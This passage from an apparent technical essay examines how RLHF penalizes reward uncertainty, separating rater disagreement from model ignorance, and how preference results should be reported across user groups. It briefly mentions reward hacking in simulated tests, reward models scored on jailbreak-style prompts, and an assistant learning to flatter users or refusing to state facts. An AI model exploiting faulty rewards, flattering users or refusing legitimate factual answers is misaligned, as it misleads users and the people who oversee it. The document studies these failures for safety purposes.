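During training, a language model may find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers try to prevent this by lowering the reward where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common penalties are versions of one formula,

adjusted reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

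where r ranges over the plausible rewards and β sets the degree of caution. Here β has no connection with how consistently people choose. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest plausible reward. If the rewards follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose four reward models score a response 5, 5, 5 and 1. The average and variance are both 4. With β = 2, the exact formula gives 3.1 and the bell-curve version gives 3. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 1.7, but the bell-curve version gives 0, which is lower than any of the four scores.

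Hahami and colleagues say that the variance is useful only if it tracks the model's ignorance. Reward models that output a spread often measure disagreement among people instead, and *RewardUQ* lists work that penalizes each kind of variance. For example, suppose a direct answer has a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability, and a bland answer has a certain reward of 1.5. With β = 2, the bell-curve penalty lowers the direct answer's score from its mean of 2 to 1, so training favours the bland answer.

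If the spread comes from ignorance, everyone would give the direct answer the same reward, but the developer doesn't yet know whether that reward is 4 or 0. Caution is reasonable in this case, and more labels would remove the penalty. If the spread comes from disagreement, half the users value the direct answer at 4 and half at 0. More labels would only confirm this, so the penalty would remain and the assistant would keep giving an answer with a lower average benefit than the direct one.

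Penalizing disagreement can still be useful when one side's objection is serious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested how often the models scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to get around an assistant's safeguards.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
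|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of rewards, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of rewards, using the lowest 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the distribution instead of the average cut the rate by more than half without reducing helpfulness. The test measured the reward models' choices, and the researchers didn't use the models to train an assistant. Using the low end also gives any sufficiently displeased group something close to a veto, whether it objects to dangerous instructions or to an unpopular opinion.

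*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests a method that penalizes ignorance and disagreement together, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases in which the system exploited a faulty reward. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with three artificial annotators. The method assumes that rewards are less accurate where annotators disagree more. That may hold when the disagreement is random noise in a simulation, but not when people disagree because they have different values.

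No penalty based on disagreement helps when the raters or reward models share a mistake, because their agreement makes the reward look certain.

### Reporting how well a system serves a population

When a developer claims that people prefer a new assistant to the old one, the claim is about the population split, averaged over many requests. Of all the oversight decisions, this one has the strongest case for using the split as the target, and it is also the easiest to support with data. One vote per comparison is enough if the raters are a random sample of the population. With 1,000 independent votes and a true share of 60%, the estimate is typically off by 1.5 percentage points. If an AI judge replaces the raters, its average will be correct as long as it is calibrated to votes from the same population, even if its probabilities don't match the split on each comparison.

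Most rater pools aren't random samples of users. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group, and 70% of that group prefer the new assistant, but only 20% of everybody else do. Then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of all users prefer it. If the rater pool contains equal numbers from both groups, only 45% of raters prefer it, and the developer would wrongly conclude that most users prefer the old assistant. Weighting the votes by each group's share of users corrects this, but only for groups the developer has recorded.

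The 60% figure is correct, but it doesn't show that most people in the smaller group are worse off by their own judgment. A report should therefore give the result for each large group, and an AI judge used to estimate those results must be calibrated within each group.

Public leaderboards have a similar problem. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from users with different needs, which in effect ranks language models by Borda count. A model ranks high by winning many comparisons, which, as with the vote on the Pell Grant, doesn't show that it gives users the greatest average benefit. A claim that a system gives accurate medical advice would also need expert verdicts.

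| Decision | Target | Data needed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block harmful answers | Idealized verdict on whether the answer is harmful | Expert verdicts or other reliable checks, especially on cases near the threshold | The filter releases errors that most raters miss and blocks answers that they merely dislike |
| Choose labels to measure disagreement | Population split, with an estimate of model ignorance | The number of votes on each item, and a test set with many votes per item | The budget goes to disagreements that are already well measured |
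| Choose cases for experts to correct | Idealized verdict | Past cases with both a judge's probability and an expert's verdict | Experts never see the errors that judges and raters share |
| Stay neutral on contested questions | Population split on each question, among informed people | Many votes per question, and a way to recognize questions with a correct answer | The assistant refuses to state facts that many people get wrong |
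| Train one assistant for many users | Benefit or harm to each person, which votes alone don't reveal | Measures of how much each response helps or hurts, recorded by group | A mild majority preference outweighs serious harm to a minority |
| Adapt an assistant to one user | That user's vote on matters of taste, and the idealized verdict on matters of fact | The user's past choices, and reliable checks of facts | The assistant learns to flatter the user |
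| Report whether a population prefers a system | Average population split, overall and by group | One vote per comparison from a representative or reweighted sample | The raters differ from the users, or the average hides a group that is worse off |
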